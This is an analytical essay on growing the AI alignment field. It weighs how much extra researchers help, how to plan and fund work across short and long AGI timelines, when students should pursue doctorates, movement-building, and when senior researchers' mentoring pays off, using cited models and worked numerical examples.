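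Small gains may still justify expanding the field. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. If λ is 0.5, a field twice the size would lower it by about seven points over five years, rather than five points. McAleese called these numbers very uncertain, but even a tenth of the extra two-point reduction would be worth far more than the added researchers' salaries.

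### What economics says about λ

Economists call the loss from duplicated research the stepping-on-toes effect. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found that λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, averages about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers in a field would speed up its progress by only about 15%.

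It would be wrong to apply the average directly to alignment. The estimates vary widely, and Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias. They also found that λ tends to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour, the relevant measure for recruitment. The AI Futures Project uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding work inside AI companies, but this is a modelling assumption, not a measurement of alignment research.

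*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper mainly attributes this to later improvements being harder to find than earlier ones. The result therefore doesn't necessarily imply a very low λ, which describes what a larger team could do on today's problems. Alignment may even be getting easier in some respects, since researchers can now study models that resemble the ones they worry about.

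Measurements from AI research itself don't help much yet. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an attempt to estimate the returns to research on language models, but the results were very uncertain. The attempt used the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Alignment progress would be harder to measure because researchers don't agree on what counts as a unit of progress. A λ between 0.2 and 0.5 is a reasonable working assumption, but the true value could easily lie outside that range.

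Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. He also thinks a shortage of people and resources has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If so, this mildly supports recruiting more alignment researchers.

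### The case against adding people

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. The number of pairs who might need to coordinate rises from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of 100.

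Brooks's law applies to alignment mainly when a team hires close to a deadline. It is less of a problem for the field, because dozens of organisations do separate work and a new employee at one rarely needs to coordinate with the others. New organisations avoid much of the work of coordinating, but they still need experienced people to start them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, has a more fundamental objection. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 are four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people help.

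In this example, 40 good researchers could finish in 25 years, with four on the serial work and 36 on everything else, and 4,000 would take just as long. The field already has far more than 40 people, so recruiting more would achieve nothing unless they included better people for the four slow projects.

Soares bases this view on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to build on subtly wrong ideas until a new generation learns enough from them to see a different approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a huge field still couldn't finish in five years.

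The 25-year figure is invented, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. If the slow projects took three years each, a large field could finish in five years. But someone who accepts Soares's numbers and expects powerful AI within a few years can't also expect human researchers to solve alignment in time. The case for recruiting has to rest on the possibility that the serial part is short.

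Soares also thinks that the most original alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, have research programmes that don't speed each other up, and capable newcomers have started their own. If every direction takes 30 years, a hundred people following a hundred directions will still need 30 years. Soares tried several ways of getting such people to work together, but none succeeded.

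He does think that assistants, collaborators and operations staff could make one of these researchers about twice as fast. That would cut the 30 years to 15, a much bigger improvement than adding more leaders would bring in his example. Taken at face value, his argument supports recruiting people to help with existing agendas.

### Why a larger field could still help

Soares's examples come from theory, and one reader of his note objected that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another reader replied that alignment hasn't reached the engineering stage, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once someone works that out, the field could use a great many engineers at once.

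A third reader questioned whether the field needs a complete theory. Rough methods that work on AI about as capable as people might be enough if that AI could then help align its successors. This is the main point of disagreement. Extra people are useful now if rough methods will do, because most of the work is then experiments and engineering, but if the field needs a deep theory, most recruits will be waiting for someone else's idea.

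Many specialists think there is useful work for more researchers to do. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research on whether solving them would substantially reduce severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one expert rated at least one area highly on both. The top areas included testing for dangerous capabilities and deception, and monitoring AI agents. Many teams can work on these in parallel.

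Eight areas rated as highly important looked intractable on that budget and schedule. Some involved securing AI systems against theft and tampering, and others involved understanding how models work internally, including eliciting the knowledge stored in them. This is roughly what Soares would expect, since practical testing ranked at the top and deeper understanding was among the slow problems.

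The survey is fairly weak evidence, though. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and just three or four experts rated most of the top areas. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of the participants because they had published on its topics, so they had reason to think well of their own fields. The survey's definition of severe harm also included harms that kill more than 100 people, and work that prevents those may do little to align a system more capable than its developers.

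If nobody knows which direction is right, researchers who disagree with one another can be useful even if they don't speed up one another's work. Suppose each research agenda has an independent 5% chance of solving alignment in time. With ten agendas, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 40%, and with 50 it would be about 92%. The real benefit is smaller because agendas often share assumptions and could all fail for the same reason.

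McAleese adds that a larger pool is useful even if progress depends more on quality than numbers, because the best person in a large group tends to be more talented than the best in a small one. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of a median one. A field of 1,000 drawn at random from that distribution would have about one person at or above that level, and a field of 10,000 would have about ten. The best researcher in the larger field would have only about 30% more research taste than the best in the smaller one, so most of the benefit comes from having a greater number of exceptional people.

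That calculation assumes that newcomers are as talented as current researchers. A tenfold expansion would add fewer than nine more at the top level if the most suitable people joined first, but it could add more than nine if those people are doing machine learning or physics and have never considered alignment. Exceptional researchers also need the freedom to follow their own ideas, and whoever runs a programme that trains everyone to extend a mentor's project may not notice them.

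### How growth could backfire

The clearest evidence on falling standards comes from research in general. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses earnings to estimate the ability of American researchers. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers' share of the workforce roughly tripled while their average ability fell by about 49%. Relative to the size of the workforce, total research talent therefore rose to about one and a half times its 1960 level, so the expansion still helped, but much less than the growth in researcher numbers suggests. The paper also cites a study of Denmark, where an expansion of doctoral places after 2002 came with a substantial drop in the average IQ of new students.

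AI safety is unlikely to dilute its talent in the same way. Most of the American decline came from the growth of college education, whereas AI safety employs a tiny fraction of the world's graduates and rejects most applicants. If its standards slip, the more likely cause is a shortage of experienced people to choose recruits and correct their mistakes. Soares allows for this in a less optimistic version of his example, in which only a tenth of the people do the job correctly, and only half the time. It then takes 1,800 people ten years to do parallel work that 90 fully effective people could have done in the same time.

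Newcomers may also crowd into the same few topics. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without guidance on priorities, they may follow the most visible labs and the prevailing ideas. Fellowships probably add to this, since fellows usually work on something close to their mentor's agenda. Trammell makes a similar point about copies of an AI model, which have similar biases. In his example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with just Einstein and Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. A field that grows fivefold but follows the same ten agendas will work faster on each without gaining the benefit of a wider search.

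Alignment research can also make AI more capable, which brings the deadline closer. Training on human ratings began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. A reader of Soares's note pointed out that methods for supervising AI on tasks people can't easily judge, if they work, often improve its abilities too.

Researchers sometimes defend such work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejects this defense because the alignment progress is usually on work that can be done in parallel, while bringing AGI closer leaves everyone less time for work that must be done serially. If AGI is 26 years away and the slowest alignment project takes 25, bringing AGI forward by two years leaves that project a year short, even if the same research completes all the parallel work. One reader replied that building AGI may also have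 serial steps, in which case research that helps only with the parallel part of AI development wouldn't bring the date forward much.

People, like ideas, can move from alignment into capabilities work. Suppose a recruitment drive trains 1,000 people, of whom 800 stay in alignment and 200 move to capabilities. If the leading companies already have 5,000 people working on capabilities and λ is 0.5, the extra 200 would speed up capabilities progress by about 2%, so AI that was three years away would arrive about three weeks sooner. The other 800 would roughly double the technical safety field and speed up its progress by about 40%. Many of the 200 would probably have taken similar jobs anyway, so the drive itself may speed up capabilities by less than 2%.

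On these assumptions the drive is clearly worthwhile, unless serial time is the only thing that counts. A single widely adopted technique could speed up AI more than 200 extra employees would, so the choice of research matters more than where a few graduates end up working. Recruiting people to evaluate models is less likely to speed up AI than recruiting people to invent better training methods.

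### When computing power or access is the limit

Extra researchers add little if they have to wait for chips. If each member of a ten-person team can design and analyse four experiments a month, the team can handle 40. If it has enough chips to run only 20, half its capacity is unused and an eleventh member adds nothing. If it has enough to run 100, it could grow to 25 people before chips became the limit. More chips let a team run more experiments at once, but even with unlimited chips each experiment would take time, because some calculations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones.

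Access to the newest models can matter even more. Researchers can study many questions on models that anyone can download, but they can't test an unreleased system unless its developer lets them. METR's small team could assess Anthropic only because the company let them see its internal figures, and a larger team without that access couldn't have done it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend both subsidised access to the most capable models and programmes to train more people.

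Which resource is scarcest therefore depends on where researchers work. METR has more trouble finding suitable staff than money. A university group may have several good students but no way to experiment on a model like the ones they are worried about. Safety researchers inside an AI company can use the newest models but may have to compete with product teams for chips. A funder could ask each group what its most recent recruit spends the most time waiting for. If the answer is a computing budget or a company's permission, paying for another researcher will mostly add one more person waiting for the same thing.

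## Should plans assume short timelines when longer ones are possible?

People planning alignment work should weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by their leverage in it, meaning how much good a given effort does if that scenario turns out to be true. Suppose a team gives short timelines a 20% chance but expects its work to do five times as much good if AI comes early. Short timelines then have a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and longer ones have a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the team should aim at short timelines even though it thinks longer ones are more likely.

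The usual reason for expecting more leverage on short timelines is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by the time AI arrives, so each of them matters more. The risk that AI takes control from people may also be higher, which leaves more risk to remove. Forethought explains that the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and that these safeguards work less well if abilities jump suddenly. Safety researchers also have close ties to the leading AI companies now, and they could lose that influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

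Longer timelines give people time to invest money, train researchers who train others, and find out which problems matter. Work on a high-risk scenario also doesn't necessarily do much to reduce the risk. If nothing people could do in a year would reduce the danger, work on a one-year scenario would achieve nothing. AI that arrives soon will probably come from today's methods, which may be unusually safe because models trained on human writing learn a great deal about human values.

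### Earlier models of when to act

In 2014, Ord argued for putting growth before specialist research because general-purpose resources such as money, skills, supporters and political influence stay useful even if the danger turns out differently from what people expected. He guessed that work on growth, or on choosing a better direction, might be worth ten times as much if people did it early. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible or draw academics into the field. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

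He assumed that most of the risk from AI was at least 25 years away. If nothing stops it, a movement that grows by 25% a year becomes about 265 times as large in 25 years, but only about three times as large in five.

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt allowed for uncertainty about the date by comparing two cases: AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) and AI arriving in the 50 years after that (*L*, for later). When nobody knows whether a problem needs a hundred hours of work or a million, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra hour is then worth half as much on a problem that will receive twice as much work. This gives

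value(*S*)/value(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work will be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done before they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so an hour of research aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at later AI, although early AI was much less likely.

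That formula assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite, that all work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. The ratio becomes

value(*S*)/value(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

where *h* is the work people have already done on each problem. The median guesses give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so growth was worth about one and a half times as much when aimed at later AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and weakly favoured putting more effort into early scenarios.

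In these models, doing the research oneself is mainly the better strategy if AI arrives early. Encouraging others to join is the strategy if it arrives later, because recruitment may take decades to produce results. This counts against the argument that short timelines call for recruitment.

The numbers are also very uncertain. Using the lowest guess for every ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Early AI looks far more probable now than it did in 2015. At even odds, with the other guesses unchanged, both models would favour early AI, by factors of 15 and 3. But Cotton-Barratt's early period runs until 2035, so the models can't help with choosing between planning for 2027 and planning for the early 2030s.

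Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how fast a funder should spend. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings. The funder maximises

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well given the research and influence built up by then. The discount rate *d*, which they set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

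The best plan usually spent between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year, and Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%. These are the approximate rates for the years up to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

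If alignment is hard and AGI is decades away, a funder does better to save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money helps most. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save. Funders who expect AGI soon should rarely hold money back in case it comes late, but those who expect it late should sometimes still spend fast if influence over developers is essential and becoming more expensive.

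One of the model's roughly 40 inputs became outdated within weeks. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money available was growing by about 20% a year, based on a total of $32.3 billion in 2022. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. Without his fortune, the same calculation gives growth of 6% or 7%. Slower growth lowers the model's best spending rate, but not to the rate at which funders were spending. By their own account, a bigger weakness is that the model leaves out research that other people would do anyway. The best schedule was also typically only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment returns, and a funder could easily lose that much by choosing mediocre projects.

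A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder that switched from being nearly certain of the later forecast to being nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed its spending to match, would improve its chance of success by about 40% in relative terms. Switching the other way would improve it by about 20%. If the problem is hard, people who are wrongly confident of short timelines have the most to gain from better forecasts. Changing the probability of either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, so a funder that is already unsure can ignore most small revisions.

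### Is a future worth more if AI comes later?

Forethought's January 2026 note compares three scenarios, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These dates are closer to those that forecasters now debate. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, in a world much like the present one. The AI safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money in time. By 2035 the world has had about another decade to get used to AI, and there is a substantial chance that China leads. By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

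People can improve the long-run future by making an AI takeover less likely, or by making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Forethought values them like this:

- Preventing takeover: the reduction in takeover risk × the value of a future without takeover.
- Improving the future: the improvement in a future without takeover × the chance of avoiding takeover.

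Alignment research mostly does the first. Arguments about leverage usually consider only how much risk people can remove, but removing risk is worth more if the resulting future is good. Two of the note's contributors, named only as Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming no takeover. In each row below, they assume that things went well in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
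|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough power going to people with good values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people reflecting and bargaining well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All of these | 21% | 27% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The future is therefore worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline by Mia's estimates and 54% more by Will's. Forethought rounds this range to 30–50%. Both thought a slower transition would give institutions more time to respond.

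Most of the difference comes from the rows about values and reflection. With only the first two rows, 2035 would be 4% better than 2027 on Mia's figures and 6% better on Will's. Mia describes several of the numbers as "illegible guesses", and Will was particularly unsure about reflection. Both said they might easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. The 30–50% figure is best treated as a reminder to ask how good the future would be, and a planner who used 0% instead would not be making an obvious mistake.

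Both contributors valued the 2045 scenario well below the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would be more likely to control the most powerful AI. Mia's estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so the note's figure of 0.14 appears to be a mistake. With the correction, Mia's estimates make 2035 about 75% better than 2045, instead of 93%. A long wait also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen. McAleese similarly argued in 2022 that a delay lowers total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with the other dangers that advanced AI could help remove.

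By these value estimates, someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this, and advises them to focus on short timelines. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035. On a short timeline, there is little time to start projects or train staff, so people are scarcer than money, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. On a longer timeline, funders might have years in which to pay for AI systems that do research about as well as people. Forethought tentatively advises those who want to improve a future without takeover to aim for around 2045, because the world is more likely to have avoided takeover by then.

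Todd is more optimistic about spending money quickly. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter, and argued that extra money would pay for better staff and more computing power. Three months later, METR's founder said money wasn't the obstacle, which fits Forethought's view better. Recruitment mostly belongs under the advice for longer timelines, because new staff take time to become productive.

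### A worked example

Forethought's comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. To see how much that matters, suppose a funder can pay for either urgent safety work by an existing team or a programme to train new researchers. The urgent work lowers takeover risk by 1 percentage point if companies automate AI research in 2027, but by only 0.4 points if they do it in 2035, because much of the work will be out of date by then. The training programme lowers the risk by 0.1 points if automation comes in 2027 and by 1 point if it comes in 2035. These numbers are invented, and far too large for one grant, but only their ratios affect the choice.

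Let a future without takeover be worth 1 in the 2027 case and 1.4 in the 2035 case, and let *p* be the probability of 2027. The expected values are

urgent work = *p* × 1 × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.4 × 1.4

training = *p* × 0.1 × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1 × 1.4

| Probability of 2027 | Urgent work | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.43 |

Training is the better grant if the probability of the 2027 case is below about 48%. If the funder thinks both futures would be equally valuable, that threshold is 40%, so accepting Forethought's estimate raises it by only eight points. A faster course would have a slightly larger effect, raising the threshold to 58% if recruits could lower the risk by 0.4 points in the 2027 case instead of 0.1.

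Judging by their November update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters would choose the urgent work on these numbers. A funder who gives 2027 a one-in-five chance would choose the training programme by a wide margin, even if they agreed with the forecasters about everything except the forecast.

### Spreading the bets

In March 2026, Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that neither of those funders should be very confident. His own median for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of scientific progress was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He recommended hedging against early AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thought governments were hedging too little, while people already working on AI risk might have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

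Ord's example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance that AI arrives before a project has much effect is *q*, the project must be at least 1/(1 − *q*) times as good as the quick alternative to be worth choosing. That is 1.25 times as good at 20%, twice at 50%, and five times at 80%. Ord guessed that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should stick with it about half the time. That guess depends on his forecast, and would be much too high for someone who gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years.

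He also accepts that direct work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which counts further against slow projects. In the comments on Lawsen (2023), *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Todd argued that this effect can be large. He suggested that if people think short, medium and long timelines are equally likely, the community might do best to put something like 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others. That split makes sense if people have nearly five times as much leverage on short timelines.

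By 2026 Todd was recommending that individuals compromise by aiming at a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario, because people can contribute more the longer they train, but the problem also becomes less neglected. He thought young people should lean towards medium timelines, since a recent graduate might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much after a decade in government. Established people have less to gain from further training and can concentrate on the next few years.

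As a rough calculation, suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving in the coming year and the field is growing by 25% a year, which makes an extra hour of work 20% less valuable next year. An hour moved from this year to next then keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its value, so postponing it is worthwhile only if the person becomes at least 56% more effective by then. A student in an intensive programme might manage that, but a researcher with ten years' experience almost certainly wouldn't.

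A community can prepare for several possible AGI dates without every member preparing for all of them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord advises that people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, while those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior position shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Someone still has to notice if too many people are planning for the same date, and Ord says he doesn't know how the whole community's work is distributed.

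### Starting or leaving a doctorate

Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, applied this reasoning to doctorates in 2023. A Metaculus forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it was already here. If work after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay leaves 45% (41/91) of a career's value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little over twice as effective. Lawsen thought such forecasts were too unreliable to take literally and that suitability for a particular doctorate mattered more.

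The calculation is less favourable now. On the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, a five-year doctorate would probably end after AI had automated coding. If the chance of finishing in time is 10%, the doctorate would have to make someone ten times as effective to be worth the delay. But this calculation treats a doctorate as pure delay. Lawsen called that badly wrong, because students do research during the degree and people who skip it also spend time learning. Some careers require a doctorate, so starting work sooner means choosing a different career.

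Cook replied that timelines should still affect how many people do doctorates, because shorter timelines raise the standard of personal fit that justifies one. This seems right and is compatible with Lawsen's view. An exceptional student with an offer from a supervisor who works on alignment could reasonably accept it under most forecasts. A student who has no clear topic and mainly hopes to become employable in six years needs long timelines for the plan to work.

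A student who has already started faces a different choice, because only the remaining time counts. Leaving with eight months to go means giving up a qualification to save eight months, while leaving in the first year might save four or five years. A job offer in alignment research is a much better reason to leave than a plan to apply for fellowships, which are hard to get into. If the thesis is already on alignment, leaving may gain very little.

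*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that students can leave if timelines shorten, though this may upset their supervisors and harm the field's reputation. Getting back into a PhD is usually harder. Lawsen notes that if the decisive evidence for short timelines is the arrival of AGI itself, it comes too late for the student to switch. A sensible student would therefore decide in advance what would make them leave, such as an offer from a particular team.

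### Students and movement-building

University groups face the same choice on behalf of other people. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a forum post from early 2025, recommends that they focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two or three years. It suggests running selective courses and small gatherings instead of large events, approaching professors with relevant interests, and steering technically able students who would need longer than three years towards AI policy. It also advises organisers who do useful research not to give it up to run a group, because the organisers' own careers have often been the groups' most valuable result.

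A reader replied that people with little experience have often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and that undergraduates might be more promising than graduate students over two years. Neither side gave figures. The reply is plausible for unusually able undergraduates, who may have more free time and fewer commitments than a doctoral student with a thesis to finish. This is a reason to choose people for their ability and available time, whatever degree they are taking.

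The post also recommends careful handovers to keep groups running in case timelines are longer. Writing down how a group works and training a successor takes a few days, while rebuilding a group that has shut down can take years.

Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, estimated how long a new student group might take to reach its full effect. In Leong's example, the organisers spend two years developing good activities and two more expanding them, then run the group for five. The last members take five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of research, for a total of 19 years. Leong concluded that the deadline for movement-building comes well before the deadline for research, and urged potential organisers to start immediately.

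Several readers drew the opposite conclusion. One wrote that if AGI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter at all, and the time for it had already passed. Another asked why people who worried about short timelines weren't moving from movement-building into alignment work. Leong replied that most of humanity's chances of survival might lie in longer timelines, where the slow work would still help.

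The delay before a group achieves anything is shorter than the 19 years, because the first members can start research long before the last ones finish. Existing programmes have also already completed their years of development, and some people become useful within months. But movement-building does lose value near a deadline, starting with the work that takes longest to produce results. Outreach to schoolchildren stops being useful first, then outreach to undergraduates, then outreach to graduate students. Persuading a working machine learning researcher to change topic can still help in the last year, as can preparing clear explanations of the risks for officials, who may suddenly want them after an alarming event.

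Some of the people who built the movement have made this shift. 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus to helping the transition to AGI go well, because it considers AGI by 2030 plausible. Todd, its co-founder, used to prefer building the effective altruism community, partly because its members could move to another cause if AI proved less important. As timelines shortened, he came to think the case for working directly on AI was stronger.

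### When the deadline moves

Most of these calculations include how useful someone's work will be but leave out what they give up to do it. The advice to university groups quotes a forecast by Kokotajlo of a 38% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2027. A student who left a degree in early 2025 because of that forecast would have given up almost two years of study by now. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again. A student who changed plans with every revision could have left, returned and left again.

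Some students think about leaving university. In *How do I plan my life*, an undergraduate due to graduate in 2028 describes seriously considering it, having calculated that they could not finish a doctorate before 2031. Hooper, in an opinion piece on a Times of Israel blog, describes students leaving MIT and Harvard because they fear the future will be settled before they graduate. Neither source shows how common this is or what happened to those who left.

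Someone who took Critch's advice in 2018, quit a job with three years of savings and never found paid work in the field would have run out of money in 2021, when powerful AI was still years away. They would then have had to take whatever job was available, just as the field was about to grow quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* gives nearly the opposite advice, listing saving and investing among the ways to prepare for AGI.

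Overwork can cancel its own benefits. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for two years while a colleague works 40, and make the generous assumption that output rises in proportion to hours. The first researcher then does three ordinary years of work while the colleague does two. If the first needs a year to recover, they are level after three years, and if recovery takes longer, the colleague moves ahead. The extra hours help only if AI arrives before the researcher is exhausted. The advice to student organisers warns that urgency combined with powerlessness leads to burnout, and suggests that emotional support could become a group's most important function.

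These losses are different from regret. Ord points out that feeling foolish when AI interrupts a long project doesn't make the project a mistake, since a good bet can lose. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt noticed that the same feeling can discourage preparation for early AI, because it is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards. People can reasonably discount the embarrassment in both cases, but they can't discount lost health, savings or qualifications in the same way, because those losses reduce what they can do if AI comes later.

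Students also bear more of the risk than forecasters or funders do. A forecaster whose predicted date passes can publish a new one, and a funder can start another programme, but a student who leaves university may not get the place back. Funders who want students to hurry could take on some of that risk by paying for a leave of absence instead of encouraging them to drop out, and by guaranteeing a salary for long enough to cover a return to the degree.

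## How should senior people divide their time?

Students can move into alignment research quickly only if someone experienced has time to supervise them. That person usually also has research to do, staff to manage, grant applications to judge and officials asking for advice. The field's scarcest resource is the time of senior people who can do these jobs well. A funder can buy computing power within months, but people usually need years of research experience to get good at choosing problems and spotting others' mistakes.

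Rapid growth makes the shortage worse. If a field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, about half its members have worked in it for at least three years. If it doubles every year, only one in eight has, so there are seven less experienced colleagues who may need help for each experienced person. A recruitment drive therefore takes up senior people's time years before it produces more senior people.

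### What employers told MATS

The best evidence on supervision comes from interviews MATS held in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Many said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations with money to hire still turn away people who need teaching.

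Employers looking for people who can work almost unsupervised rely mainly on having worked with someone or on a strong recommendation from a researcher they trust. They learn more from this than from a degree, an interview or even a publication. Their caution is reasonable, because a bad hire takes supervision away from everyone else. But it leaves juniors unable to get the experience employers ask for. Each employer would prefer someone else to train juniors, since those who become good may take a job elsewhere.

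Some large organisations had experienced staff with time to supervise more juniors, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

The interviews support these points only in a general way. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote up his impressions, so there are no figures for how many employers made each point or how many hours supervision takes. MATS chose the organisations itself and spoke to few people in governance. It also raises money to train researchers, so it benefits if readers conclude that the field needs more training. But it has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb the junior researchers it produces.

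An earlier study for MATS gives a somewhat different picture. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews, initially to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was mainly what held AI safety back. They found this partly true, mostly for mid-sized organisations. Groups with fewer than ten staff were usually short of money and wanted Iterators to run experiments. By about 20 staff, groups badly needed Amplifiers, who know enough to do research but are better at managing people and projects. Few employers wanted Connectors, who come up with new research directions, because most small groups had already formed around one.

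That last result is weak evidence of how many Connectors the field needs. As one reader pointed out, asking existing organisations about Connectors is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since someone who would start a new organisation doesn't fill a vacancy at an existing one. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

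The two studies can't show how much the supervision shortage grew between them, because they used different samples and neither tallied the answers people gave. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up learned that nobody had formally checked. Employers' predictions about whom they will want in two years therefore deserve less weight than their accounts of whom they can't hire now.

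### When mentoring pays

Whether a senior researcher should mentor depends on how much research they give up and how soon the juniors make up for it. Suppose the researcher produces one unit of research a year and spends 30% of one year training three juniors, which loses 0.3 units. If each junior then adds 0.3 units a year, together they make up the loss in four months, so mentoring breaks even 16 months after training starts. If the same effort goes into one junior who adds only 0.1 units a year, breaking even takes four years.

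More generally, suppose training lasts *m* years and costs the mentor *c* units of research. If *n* juniors then each add *a* units a year, and continued supervision costs *s* units a year, mentoring breaks even after

*t* = *m* + *c*/(*na* − *s*)

years. If *na* is no larger than *s*, it never does. The table shows what happens when parts of the three-junior example change.

| Change to the example | Breaks even after |
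|---|---|
| No change | 16 months |
| Mentor gives 15% of the year instead of 30% | 14 months |
| Training lasts six months instead of a year, still at 30% | 8 months |
| Each junior adds 0.1 units a year instead of 0.3 | 24 months |
| Supervision continues at 30% of the mentor's time | 18 months |
| Juniors add 0.1 each and supervision continues at 10% | 30 months |
| Juniors add 0.1 each and supervision continues at 30% | Never |

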